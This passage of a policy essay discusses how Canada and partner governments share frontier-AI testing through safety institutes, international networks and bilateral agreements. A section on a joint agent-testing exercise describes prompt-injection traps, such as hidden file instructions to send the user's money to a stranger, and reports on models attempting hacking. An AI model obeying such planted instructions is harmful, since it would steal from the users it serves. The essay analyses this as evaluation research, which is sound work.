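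The government has learned from one of AIDA's mistakes. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the new regulator as independent, but Solomon has said that one of his first acts after C-36 passes will be to tell the regulator to issue guidance on using personal data to set prices.

Canada would probably do best to regulate frontier models with a separate, short act that applies only to the few companies that train them. The act could set its threshold by the amount of computing power used in training, as the EU does, so it would not need to define "high-impact". Much of the text already exists in the 2023 amendments, including the duty to report near misses, the power to test a model and the emergency power to stop one. Parliament could add protection for whistleblowers, which AIDA seems to have lacked, and start with the reports that developers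 already have to file in California.

Canada, like Britain, could wait to make tests compulsory, because developers might keep new models out of the country rather than submit them for testing. The emergency power would be hard to use without good evidence of danger. Until CAISI tests frontier models itself, that evidence would have to come from AISI, another foreign institute or the developer.

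## Sharing the work among governments

Canada doesn't need to find every dangerous model itself. Developers sell much the same models in Ottawa, Canberra and Nairobi, so a weakness that AISI finds in London probably affects the models used in all three cities. A country with no frontier developers could leave much of the testing to others, depending on which parts of the work one government can do for another.

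### What one government can borrow from another

Software is the easiest to share. AISI gives away its Inspect toolkit, and Singapore has a similar one called Moonshot. Surveys of the science are also easy to share. In May 2024, according to AISI, representatives of 30 countries contributed to an interim report on the safety of advanced AI. The Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and AISI ran its secretariat.

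Sharing private tests would help more than sharing scores. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on its long hacking tasks, so a few hundred attempts are cheap once specialists have written the tasks. With a copy of those tasks, Canada's CAISI could check AISI's result and then test the next model itself. But each copy makes a leak more likely, and leaked tasks can end up in training data. CAISI proposes separate levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* AISI could then tell Canada how it got past a model's safeguards without telling the public.

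Secret intelligence is harder to share. Britain and Canada already exchange it through the Five Eyes alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, so AISI could probably share a finding about weapons with Canada more easily than with Kenya.

Access to unreleased models is even harder to share, because developers grant it to a particular tester. AISI presumably can't give CAISI an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Canada also has to make its own legal decisions. A British test may show that a model can break into a hospital network, but Canadian ministers have to decide how much of that risk to accept and what to order a company to do.

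### The International Network

The main group for sharing this work has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name describes the work better and may also suit a US administration that rejects international AI rules.

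Britain is coordinating the Network in 2026. In February, members agreed on eight points, including that evaluators should state the purpose of each test, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members had not settled how much evaluators should disclose, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

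The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide, *Best Practice* (2026), when members met in Seoul in July. The guide covers automated tests that use existing evaluations, mainly to measure models' abilities. It leaves out AI agents, attacks on safeguards, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. A new institute could use the guide to compare chatbots, but it would need much more help to repeat AISI's hacking tests. Members plan to give agents particular attention next.

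According to the guide, testers comparing models should always mark answers in the same way, but whether they should give every model the same prompt depends on what they want to know. A prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability, so testers looking for each model's best performance may need different prompts. Two competent institutes can therefore get different scores for the same model, and outsiders can't tell why unless both publish their settings.

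In 2024 AISI hoped that a network would spread the work more efficiently and make it simpler for developers to deal with many countries. So far members have mostly shared methods, and there is little public evidence that they divide the testing of new models among themselves.

### Nine governments test AI agents

Every member of the Network except the United States took part in its third joint exercise, which was about how to test AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the exercise's two strands, both meant to improve testing methods rather than rank models.

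| | Fraud and data leaks | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | UK |
| Models tested as agents | One larger closed model and one smaller open model | Two open models |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119 hacking and coding challenges, ten attempts each |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, Australia and the EU AI Office |
| Canada's part | Translated the Farsi tasks and marked the results | Helped analyse the results |

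In Singapore's strand, the agents had simulated tools, such as email and bank accounts. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as making a fake identity. Others were innocent but contained a trap. For example, a file might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a batch of tweets might include a password. An agent passed if it refused the harmful request or completed the innocent one safely. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%.

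People and two other AI models marked the runs separately. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the AI judges were usually more lenient than the people. A government that borrowed an automated judge without checking it in its own languages could therefore get falsely reassuring results.

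Canada found that both models were less safe overall in Farsi than in English, with the larger one's pass rate falling from 57% to 47%. But both seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi. The Canadian team thought the models were worse at following such instructions rather than more cautious, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. An institute without Farsi speakers might have taken the result as good news. This is a strong reason for a country to do some of its own testing, even if it relies on others for everything else.

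Small differences in method also affected the figures. France's section gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 60%, which is equivalent to passing about five more tasks than in Canada's figure. The two teams may have treated unclassifiable runs differently.

For the cyber strand, the three institutes running the tests agreed on a common set-up, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark made the most difference. Changing the prompts or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model (Model E) but barely affected the other (Model F). The report's closing list of findings mistakenly reverses the two, naming Model F as the one that did worse.

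Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's. One challenge misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. If several institutes borrow the same faulty test, their scores may agree because of the fault.

The institutes also found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no extra successes, though they warned that this might not hold for more capable models. AISI announced the exercise in July 2025, and by March 2026 it and Irregular had shown that newer models made good use of far larger token budgets. Governments that borrow testing methods therefore also need to check regularly that they still work.

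The exercise is only indirect evidence on whether one institute can rely on another's results. Seah and colleagues show how much a score can depend on the judge, the language and the state of the test environment, but they don't appear to compare different institutes' scores from identical runs. Three institutes could test this directly by running the same tasks on the same model without seeing one another's results. They would have to allow for chance, which could easily explain the difference between scores of 83% and 87% on a 100-question test.

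### Agreements between two countries

Britain and Canada agreed to work together in May 2024, six months before CAISI opened. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) lists staff secondments, shared priority access to Britain's new computing facilities, and joint research on "systemic" safety, which concerns AI's effects on society as a whole.

CAISI went on to take part in the Network's exercises and back AISI's Alignment Project, which by February 2026 had £27 million and was funding 60 research projects. But there seems to be no public record of how many staff moved between the institutes or how much British computing power Canada used. In October 2026 the two governments agreed to "explore" staff exchanges, which suggests the 2024 promise had produced few.

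AISI works with the US testing centre under a memorandum that the two governments signed on 1 April 2024, described in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). By the end of that year, the two institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

In July 2026 they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and published the results a week after its release. Kimi K3 once completed AISI's simulated corporate attack, but the US testing centre (2026) reported that the model reached only step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a second test, which used 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious kind of attack. The best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

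The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. Even so, a rough answer within a week is more useful to network defenders than a precise one three months later.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, proposes making such joint assessments permanent. It argues that Beijing would find joint results harder to dismiss as American protectionism. That argument would be more convincing if the partners tested American models on the same terms. According to the article, the US centre tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. A foreign partner waiting to publish might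 have made them decide sooner. The 2024 agreement covered shared access to models, but it did not stop the White House from asking American developers in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI.

Britain also has agreements with Germany and Australia. Under the agreement with Australia, signed in May 2026, the two countries' institutes will share research, testing methods and information about AI's abilities and risks. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Canada signed a memorandum with Australia in March 2026.

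Such agreements require few resources and give officials a contact in the other government. But they are an inefficient way to connect many countries, since the Network's ten members would need 45 of them to link every pair.

### Canada's technology stability board

On 14 September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a global "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Carney propone organismo globale per la stabilità tecnologica per l'IA*. Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018.

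The G20, a group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 after the global financial crisis. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and the bodies that write international financial standards. It looks for dangers to the financial system, recommends responses and checks whether members have carried them out. Each year, for example, it lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, though it can't fine them. A committee in Basel sets rules on how much extra capital those banks must hold, and national regulators enforce those rules.

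An AI board could work in a similar way, identifying the models that need the most scrutiny, asking the International Network to develop the tests, and leaving enforcement to national regulators. But most countries, including Britain and Canada, have no regulator for frontier models. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, told G20 finance ministers in August that many countries had no protocols for managing the development and release of advanced models, as Erkul Dayanc (2026) reported in *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*.

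Measurement is also less settled in AI than in banking. Regulators argue about how much capital a bank needs, but they have detailed rules for counting it, while AI testers are still working out how to compare agents. International banking rules can also take a decade to come into force, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks.

Canada would also have less influence over AI than it has over finance. Two Canadian banks are on the list of globally important banks, so other countries need Canada's regulators to supervise them well. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and a board without those two governments would have little power over those companies.

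Canada has not made clear how much the board would do. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that it would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity. That would go well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which doesn't inspect banks itself. To test models, the board would need its own specialists, secure laboratories and access to unreleased models, which would make it an international version of AISI. If it only coordinated national institutes, it would be much cheaper and could start sooner. Solomon discussed the idea with G7 ministers in September, and the November budget included a plan to explore it, but no such board existed by early December.

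### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street set out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
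- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could turn the second and third guardrails into rules fairly soon, by setting a deadline for reporting incidents and giving outside testers a right of access. The fourth is an aim rather than a rule, and the first is much harder to turn into a rule because AISI has told the prime minister that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems.

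Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. He has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could save them years of work. But AISI has only a little over 100 technical staff, and advising other governments takes them away from testing models. Training foreign staff at AISI would be a better use of the team's time than running tests for other countries one by one.

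Unlike the International Network, the G20 includes China, which is a big advantage. But it works by consensus and can't make binding law. Britain may have to choose between a weak text that everyone signs and a stronger one that only some members accept. Bailey supports putting AI at the centre of Britain's presidency and has called for more international testing and access to the latest American models, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*.

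### American opposition and rival plans

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The next day, the chief executives of two leading AI companies told the Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

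American companies could follow the Manchester Compact voluntarily, but the US government could still stop them from sharing a model abroad. Foreign testers might leak a model or learn about weaknesses in American systems before anyone has fixed them, which is a more serious reason for caution than Trump's talk of a "globalist scheme". Britain and Canada could partly address this concern by agreeing security rules for testers and giving the United States a short head start on fixing weaknesses.

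The US government still cooperates to some extent. It remains in the International Network and tested Kimi K3 with AISI. It seems willing to share measurement but not rules, so for now Britain and Canada can probably get more from it by asking for joint tests than for a regulator.

Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries want to go further, and have proposed compulsory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* supports the plan and argues that governments can create such bodies quickly, as they did with the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. It also cites the global minimum tax on companies, a less encouraging example because Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement when he returned to office.

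China is building a separate organisation, the new World AI Cooperation Organization, through which President Xi Jinping promised in July to cooperate across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). If the organisation develops its own tests, a government deciding whether to use a Chinese model could receive conflicting assessments and would then need staff who could judge which one to believe.

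### Canada's money for Yoshua Bengio

When asked in September whether Canada was leading on AI safety, Solomon pointed to its proposed chatbot rules and its C$150 million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. That investment is three times CAISI's original five-year budget.

The money supports LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded. LawZero wants to build an AI system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Such a system could estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block it if the risk is too high. If this works and LawZero publishes the method, every country could benefit, including those that can't afford a testing institute.

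LawZero's research may take years or fail, though, and developers would still have to adopt the result. It also won't show a Canadian minister whether a model due out next month is dangerous. The government could get some benefit from the money sooner by asking LawZero to let CAISI test its prototypes. CAISI's staff would get practice on an advanced system whose developer has good reason to cooperate.
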